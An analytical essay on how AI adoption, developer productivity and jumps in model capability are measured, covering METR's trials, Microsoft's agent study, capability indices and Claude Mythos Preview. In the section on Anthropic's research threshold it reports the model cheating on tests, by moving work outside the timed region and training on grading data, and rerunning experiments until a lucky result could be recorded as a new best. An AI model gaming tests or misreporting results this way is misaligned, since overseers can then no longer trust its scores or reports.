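Companies often describe adoption by the share of their code that AI writes. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's new production code. By September the share was about 90%, according to *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026). Google's share rose from just over a quarter in late 2024 to 75% in 2026, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). None of these figures dates from the months around November 2025, so they cannot show whether there was a break in the trend then.

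A model can write most of a company's code without taking over most of its work. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, cites the company's filing as saying that each engineer added over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If an engineer still wrote as much by hand as in 2024, that code would make up only about 2% of their total, even though they had handed over none of their old work. Anthropic's research accelerated much less, by about 1.9 times that autumn according to METR's estimate. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives a more modest measure, the share of the work of building the company's next models that Claude leads.

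More code also means more to check. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 their individual output had risen, but the time they spent on reviews, the bugs per developer and the incidents per change had all grown several times faster.

### METR's randomised trial

Adoption data cannot show how long the same work would have taken without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that tested this for METR between February and June 2025. The researchers paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each. The developers worked on large open-source projects they had known for an average of five years.

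The developers described each task first, and chance then decided whether they could use AI for it. They could on 136 tasks and could not on 110. Fixing the tasks in advance matters because people with AI may write longer code or split their work into more pieces, which makes them look more productive. When they could use AI, most of them worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated

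S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and found that S was 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers were slower with AI. They had expected it to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had shortened them by 20%. On a task that takes an hour without AI, they would have taken about 71 minutes and believed they had taken 48. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

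Screen recordings suggest that the developers lost time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, although they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than they did without AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions. They lost more time on familiar kinds of task, where they needed little help.

The simple averages differed by 34%. The estimate is lower because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 people and its interval nearly reaches zero. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may well save time on new projects or unfamiliar code. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes an earlier randomised trial with 4,867 developers at several companies, in which AI raised output by 26% on average, mostly among junior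 staff. That trial measured output rather than the time needed for fixed tasks.

METR's result casts doubt on the first premise of the argument from adoption. After the experiment, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some may have wrongly believed it made them faster. Others may have accepted slower work because it was easier, and one said that working with AI "felt like less effort". A tool that makes work more pleasant helps its user, but an employer who pays by the hour may not think that justifies slower work. Continued use is therefore much stronger evidence that people value a tool than that it saves them time.

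### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The trial began three months before Opus 4.5 came out, so it provides little evidence about that model.

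METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but might take 20 hours by hand. Suppose AI saves a developer 5% of the time on half of all tasks and 60% on the other half, and the two halves are equally long. The average saving is 32.5%, but if the developer holds back every task in the 60% half, the measured saving will be only 5%.

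METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this selection worse. Some developers left some of the tasks they had to do without AI unfinished, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could no longer say how long a task had taken.

Despite these problems, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) interprets the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially. A speedup is a reasonable conclusion, since the estimate for returning developers moved from slower to faster and the known biases mostly make savings look smaller. Its size remains uncertain, and METR calls its data very weak evidence on that question. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a 12% speedup on tasks where developers expected AI to save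 at least an hour, and 5% on the others.

The refusals are also a kind of adoption data, since developers who turn down paid work to avoid working without AI clearly value it. But the first trial showed that developers can be wrong about how much time AI saves them. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and experiments with fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to do all their tasks with AI or all of them without it, instead of assigning AI use task by task. Developers could then not hold back particular tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to join.

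### What technical workers report

Surveys avoid these difficulties by relying on people's own estimates. METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026 how much AI had changed their work. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The difference would make sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. For example, someone may now use AI to make an attractive chart in ten minutes instead of a day, even though the chart isn't worth a day's work.

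The respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. This looks like a steady rise, but three yearly figures could not show a sudden change between them, and two of them rely on memory or guesswork.

The 2025 figure covers the period of METR's first trial, when developers believed they were working about 1.25 times as fast as normal but were actually working at 0.84 times their normal speed. If people in 2026 overestimated by the same proportion, a reported threefold speedup would really be about twofold. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same. METR's own staff, who know about this error, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

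METR also asked how much salary people would give up to keep AI for a month. The median answer was 29%, which suggests that they find it useful. But the question was hypothetical, and the employer receives much of the benefit. The sample is also unlikely to be typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

### Colleagues, managers and company policy

The second premise is that the model caused a rise in use. At work, however, people often use a tool because their colleagues do. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. The company had given them Copilot CLI, a coding agent from its subsidiary GitHub, and some of them also had Claude Code from the company.

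The best predictor of whether an engineer would try Copilot CLI was how many colleagues under the same senior manager already used it. If more than a quarter did, the odds of trying it in a given week were 216% higher than if none did. At those odds, a 2% weekly chance would become about 6%. If the engineer's direct manager used it, the odds were 82% higher. Similar people tend to work together, so influence may not explain all of this. Still, use can spread through a company for months after a release without any change in the model.

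At some companies, using AI is not entirely voluntary. *Vibe Coding* notes that Shopify made the use of AI "a baseline expectation" and requires teams that want to hire to show why AI cannot do the job. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a report that a dashboard at Meta ranked employees by the number of tokens they used. The top user averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Such rankings give employees a reason to use AI whether or not it helps.

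Company policy can also end the use of a tool that works. Soon after the study period, Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their analysis before the announcement so that they would not mistake a required switch for engineers' own choice.

To see whether the agents increased output, the researchers also estimated how many changes engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January would have completed without it. They based this estimate on the output of engineers who never used one. The users completed 24% more changes than predicted, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. To check the method, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025 and found a difference of −1.1%, which is compatible with zero.

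The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a decline small enough to be chance. Novelty therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though the researchers cite an earlier study of Cursor in which the benefit had disappeared by the third month. The engineers chose whether to use an agent rather than being assigned at random, and those who started in the first week may have had work better suited to agents that spring. A completed change may also be small or need fixing later. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents.

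### Retention

Continued use is better evidence that a tool is useful than first use, because curiosity wears off. At Microsoft, engineers who had often used an older version of Copilot in their code editor had up to 83% higher odds of trying the new agent, but 12% to 15% lower odds of continuing to use it. They may have been open to AI tools in general but satisfied with the one they had. Engineers who had completed the most changes before the rollout were more likely both to try the agent and to continue using it. However, continued use only meant using the agent on at least five of the first 14 days, which is a short test.

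OpenRouter's users can easily switch between companies' models, so it is more informative when they stay with one. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. People who started with the same models in later months left much faster. One explanation is that the early group had work that no previous model could do. They would have tried each new release on that work, built their software around the first model that succeeded, and then had little reason to switch.

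If this is right, a loyal first group shows when a model became good enough for some kind of work. But the first people to try a new model may be more committed than those who follow, and rebuilding software to use a better model costs money. The first users of GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, also stayed while later groups left, but they may have been waiting for a lower price rather than a new ability. Some people who stopped using DeepSeek's models came back a few months later, which is harder to explain by inertia because they had already left once.

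Anthropic's customers seem less attached to particular models. About 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models released since April, according to an analyst quoted by 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. These customers switched models but stayed with the company, so a count of loyal users per model would miss them.

The same article reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, a net revenue retention of 900%. This figure measures total spending, so it can be high even if most customers leave. For example, if 100 customers spent $1 each last year, and 90 of them left while the other ten now spend $90 each, net revenue retention is also 900%.

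### Useful abilities that go unused

Low use does not prove that a model is useless. Willison had access to Opus 4.5 for over a month before he relied on agents for real work. He recalls that in June 2026 the US government placed Fable 5 under export controls three days after its release. Users did not get it back until 1 July, so their use of it stopped even though the model's abilities had not changed.

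Spending outside programming is still low. Rijo reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person who uses Claude's business version for other work. According to 许, large American companies that are Anthropic customers spend an average of under 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic. Models may be less useful for work outside programming, which is often harder to check than code. Many employees also may not know what the models can do, or their employers may not let them connect the models to the necessary files. Spending figures alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

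In the Microsoft study, engineers with many colleagues already using the agent had 66% higher odds of continuing to use it. If they had started only to keep up with their colleagues, we would expect them to drop it more often than people who had found it on their own. This suggests that some engineers in teams where nobody used the agent would have benefited from it but never tried it. However, pressure from colleagues could also keep people using a tool they do not need. To find out whether the agent helps, a company would have to introduce it to randomly chosen teams and compare their work with that of the other teams.

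## How large is a jump? Scales of ability and the case of Claude Mythos Preview

Adoption can show that a model has become good enough for some task, but not how much better it is than the previous model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described its benchmark scores as "a striking leap" over those of Claude Opus 4.6. People then disagreed about the size of the leap, partly over facts and partly over what it means to call one improvement larger than another.

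### Ordinal and interval scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The runner-up in a race may finish a tenth of a second behind the winner and a minute ahead of the next runner, but the places are still 1, 2 and 3. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts anywhere on the scale. Warming from 20 °C to 30 °C is half as large a change as warming from 100 °C to 120 °C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so 2 °C is not twice as hot as 1 °C.

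The claims "this jump was twice as big as the last one" and "progress is speeding up" both compare differences, so they make sense only on an interval or ratio scale. Suppose three successive models score 10, 20 and 40. The second step is twice as large as the first if we plot the raw scores, the same size if we plot their logarithms, and four times as large if we plot their squares. All three graphs put the models in the same order, so if the measure captures only the order of the models' abilities, the data give no reason to prefer one graph to another.

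Lewis (2026) argues in the August essay *General capability* that no current measure of AI is an interval scale of ability. A benchmark score is a valid count of correct answers, but a pupil who gets six out of ten maths questions right is not 50% better at maths than one who gets four. Equal gains in score can also differ in practical value. An autopilot may be useless until it eliminates the last fraction of a percent of failures, whereas a model that makes scientific breakthroughs would be valuable at almost any success rate.

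Elo ratings come closer, since a given lead always means the same odds of winning. That works for chess, where being good at the game is almost the same as winning it. Elsewhere, winning can depend on more than ability. Lewis imagines two job applicants, Alice and Bob, with Alice 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always pick Alice, but one who can detect only differences of 50% will often pick Bob. Alice's rating as an applicant would be much higher with the first employer, although her productivity is the same.

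### If time horizons measured ability

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, looks more promising because minutes have a true zero and true multiples. Lewis considers what would follow if ability were proportional to the 50% horizon, which he gives as 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than the distance from zero to Opus 4.5, so on that assumption one routine update would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

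This implication follows whenever a quantity more than doubles between releases. It would still hold if we multiplied every horizon by a constant, perhaps because real work is messier than METR's tasks, or added a constant to each. It no longer holds if we count progress in doublings. METR gave one version of GPT-4 a horizon of 3.6 minutes. Going from there to Opus 4.5 took about 6.3 doublings, and going from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 took 1.3. On that scale, the update added about a fifth as much progress as the models had made between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

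Lewis prefers the logarithm because the time people need seems to rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them. With textbooks and several weeks, he might solve an examination question that a doctoral student in mathematics could do quickly, but he doubts that their abilities differ by the same factor as their times. Psychologists who study test-taking often model completion times as rising exponentially with difficulty. If they are right, steady growth in ability would produce exponential growth in horizons. Each additional 6% of METR's tasks that a model completes corresponds to roughly one doubling of its horizon.

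Lewis concedes that his example is favourable. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and its horizon was very uncertain. At an 80% success rate, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was only 40% as large as all the progress up to Opus 4.5. But the gain from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 exceeded all the progress up to Opus 4.1 at both success rates, with smaller margins of error.

One reply is that the exponential curve is the right one for work. Employers pay by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much. Lewis sees some merit in this but thinks task length is only loosely connected to economic value. While horizons grew from about one hour to five, the results of METR's trials with software developers went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speedup of about 20%. Those trials had the problems described earlier, so they are a poor measure of how loose the connection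 is. Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI progress, because people at least know why they care about them.

Another reply is that very unequal differences can be compared without a full interval scale. Lewis himself accepts that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do, although nobody has a proper unit of democracy. Similarly, people can see that the distance from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 is greater than the distance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which is why the implication of the horizon scale seems absurd. His argument is therefore much stronger against exact multiples, such as "1.9 times as fast", than against rough comparisons.

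Measurement of AI ability may also improve. Early thermometers gave different readings because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, and scientists arrived at a true temperature scale by refining theory and instruments together. Lewis allows that AI might follow the same path. At present, though, the instruments for measuring AI differ far more than thermometers did. One shows a nearly straight line and another shows an exponential curve.

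### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The straight line comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. It uses the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models whose ability is near D. With α = 1, the curve gives these scores:

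| Ability minus difficulty (C − D) | Score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

If one model scores 27% on a benchmark and another scores 88%, they are three units apart. If the stronger model scores 27% on a second benchmark, that benchmark must be three units harder than the first. A newer model that takes only the second benchmark and scores 50% is four units above the weakest model, even though the two never took the same test. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. According to Lewis, it uses about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have taken fewer than half of the tests.

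The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, which is harmless, as it is with Celsius and Fahrenheit. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the index and scores 150 on the current one. The assumed shape of the curve matters more because it determines which gains count as equal. On this curve, an improvement from 50% to 73% is as large as one from 88% to 95%. If the curve were a straight line between 0% and 100%, the first improvement would be more than three times as large as the second.

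The data do not show which shape is right. Lewis points out that in Epoch's comparison, the S-shaped curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line 86.8%. He considers this a fairly minor problem, since most reasonable curves would give a similar overall picture. He is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without this assumption, the results determine only the order of the models.

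This matters because new benchmarks keep replacing old ones. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and regards this as consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons that October. Lewis suspects that the tests may explain both accelerations. Around then, developers introduced reasoning models, and researchers introduced many benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models were good at. The newer benchmarks have an average α about 1.5 times that of the older ones, so the same gain in ability raises scores more. METR's set of tasks also changes from very short actions to longer projects at about the same point in the trend.

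Lewis does not claim to have shown that the acceleration was an illusion, since a real one would produce the same patterns. Epoch AI has addressed a related objection, that frequent releases can make progress look faster. It selected the data points in four ways and fitted eight trend shapes to each selection, and its main conclusions held in every case. This answers the objection about release dates well, but it doesn't answer Lewis's, because all the fits use the same scales.

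### Months ahead of trend

Researchers can also express a jump in time:

months ahead = (model's score − trend's score on that date) / trend's growth per month

If an index has been rising by 12 points a year and a new model scores 7 points above the trend line, the model is seven months ahead of trend. The index's units cancel, so people who have never heard of the index can understand the result.

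This measure depends less on the choice of scale than it may seem. Squaring all the scores turns the trend line into a curve, but the new model still has a score that the curve reaches seven months later. However, no earlier model has scored as high as the new one, so the researcher must extend the trend by assuming that it would have stayed straight on this scale. Someone who expects a straight line on another scale will get a different number of months.

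One can also check the size of a jump later by counting the months until another developer's model matches the new one on the same tests. This avoids the problem because it only requires ranking the models. However, the result comes too late to inform a decision about release, and it depends as much on the competitors as on the model.

### Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index

Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, built from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. In the *System Card* for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the AECI to check whether its progress had sped up. The company kept only the models that had set a new high, chose a breakpoint, and fitted one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it. The slope ratio is the later line's growth per year divided by the earlier line's.

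The ratio ranged from 1.86, with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, to 4.3, with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. The range is wide because a late breakpoint leaves very few models on the second line, so its slope depends heavily on release dates. If a model gains 8 points in two months, the slope is 48 points a year, but if the company waits another two months to announce the same model, the slope is 24. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

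The score itself was also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure how far it surpassed other models. Anthropic was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

Nine days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that it beat Opus 4.6 on several important benchmarks but fell short of Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.7 returned to the earlier trend. Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month ahead of the trend, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead.

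Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes this as evidence that Mythos Preview did better because it was larger. If so, the jump came from a one-time increase in size, and the underlying pace of progress had not changed. The result weighs against a general acceleration by April. It is weaker evidence about what came afterwards, because Opus 4.7 appeared too soon to benefit much from any help that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic's researchers. The slope ratio could not reflect Opus 4.7 at all, since it excludes any model that does not set a new high.

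### Why Anthropic judged its research threshold uncrossed

Anthropic used a set of automated research tasks to help rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automated AI research described earlier. A model that failed the tasks probably lacked abilities it would need to cross that threshold. But Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, exceeded the human standard on nearly all of them, so the tasks could no longer show that a model was below the threshold.

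The scores were also a poor measure of the jump. In one task, the model has to make code run faster, and Anthropic counts a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of expert work. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold in the standard harness but 427-fold in an experimental one, so a different harness was enough to put the older model ahead. Mythos Preview also found two ways of cheating that Anthropic had not seen in these tests before. It moved work outside the part of a program that the test timed, and it trained a forecasting model on the data meant for grading that model. Anthropic excluded those attempts.

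The survey of 18 staff members provided little more evidence. Only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level colleague, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness. Even if these 18 were a random sample, one "yes" would be compatible with a true share from almost zero to 27%. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have changed some respondents' minds, as they had with the previous model. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in the company's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and thought it provided little evidence about the level of risk.

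*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains what the fourfold productivity gain that technical staff reported would mean if taken literally. The company would benefit as much from its AI as it would if all its technical staff worked four times as fast without AI, including in meetings. Redwood thinks a speedup of that size is very unlikely. People may be right about how much faster they finish certain tasks but still overstate the effect on their work as a whole.

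Anthropic relied most on its daily experience with the model, which it found hard to document. The *System Card* gives examples of the model's failures. A user who asked for a technical tutorial found four errors in it, some of them after asking the model to check its facts. In another case, the model finished optimising a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on unchanged code, until it got a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best.

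An outside test was more favourable. The model had to rediscover five insights from an unpublished piece of machine-learning research. It found four, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find the same four. The model missed the fifth partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and tested them too little, and partly because it ran out of time.

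To explain the bend in the index, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that they had made them without significant help from AI. This finding is its most direct evidence, but the details are secret. The company also investigated early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

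Anthropic added, correctly, that a slope measured up to the release of Mythos Preview reflects the work of earlier models. The index therefore could not show whether Mythos Preview would speed up the next round of research. The company concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

### How large was the jump in cybersecurity?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access to organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

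For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Even a three-month lead for Mythos Preview, the low end of its interval, would be a noticeable jump, but the estimate depends on a straight line fitted to little more than a year of models.

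Epoch also had to decide what score to treat as the maximum. One benchmark's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws can be exploited as the test requires, so Epoch set the maximum at 65%. A raw score of 50% then becomes 77%, which on the curve above raises a model's estimated ability relative to the benchmark from 0 to 1.2 units. In this case, any maximum of 50% or more gave nearly the same overall results.

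Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch found that this claim had some basis, because it relied on results from several benchmarks run on an early internal version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. Several of the tests first used to compare the two models were also too easy to separate them, and both scored close to the maximum. In Anthropic's own run of one such test, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in all ten attempts. The gap became visible only when researchers published harder tests.

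The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because models already score near the maximum on every benchmark for it. Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The timing fits the release of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits, so they were also searching much harder. If the number of flaws found is proportional to the amount spent, spending 3.6 times as much would explain the whole increase in May even if the model were no better. More searching usually brings diminishing returns, so spending would probably have to rise by more than that to explain the increase.

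Earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples, though recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding an unknown one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, but said the model had not found any new kinds of flaw.

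The clearest dissent came from the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used and heavily audited library for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than the tools he had used before. Curl is a single project, and other AI tools had already searched it, so few flaws may have been left to find. Those earlier searches also make it a useful test, because a model far better at discovery than those tools should find more of what they had missed.

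Epoch concluded that the model was a large advance in exploitation and possibly only a modest one in discovery. It may still have made a practical difference to discovery, because it raised fewer false alarms and judged the severity of flaws better. Both reduce the time people spend checking its reports, which can matter as much for usefulness as the number of flaws it finds.

### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

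The April data had left open whether progress was accelerating, and by the autumn researchers could look for evidence. METR estimated from internal data and about 15 interviews that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the baseline rate.

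The main public evidence again compares growth rates on the AECI. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, but thought factors other than AI had probably influenced it in late 2025.

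Unreleased models partly explain why the view of the pace of progress changed after April. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models could still see a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos Preview. That reading no longer fits once the recent internal models are included, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who follow only public models may therefore notice a change of pace late.

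Lewis's objection applies to this estimate as much as to the earlier ones. "Twice as fast" compares slopes, so it assumes that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in ability. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that the link between well-specified tasks and wider ability is uncertain. The ratio fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

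METR had other evidence, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report and redacted most of the key evidence. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute they need to match an older model. This doesn't require an interval scale of ability, only a way to tell when two models are equally good. If METR's estimates were of this kind, the redactions removed some evidence that might have answered Lewis's criticism and left the public with the evidence most exposed to it.

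Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a legitimate reason, since a precise account of what makes research faster would help competitors. But the company being assessed also decided how much of the assessment readers could check. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to describe them in general terms, though it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Publishing everything might not have settled the argument, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

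The redactions matter most near the threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. The private version's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

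Cotra, whose colleagues at METR carried out the investigation, thinks their report shows that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz agrees that the company deserves credit for allowing the investigation. He wants more of the evidence released, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena it.
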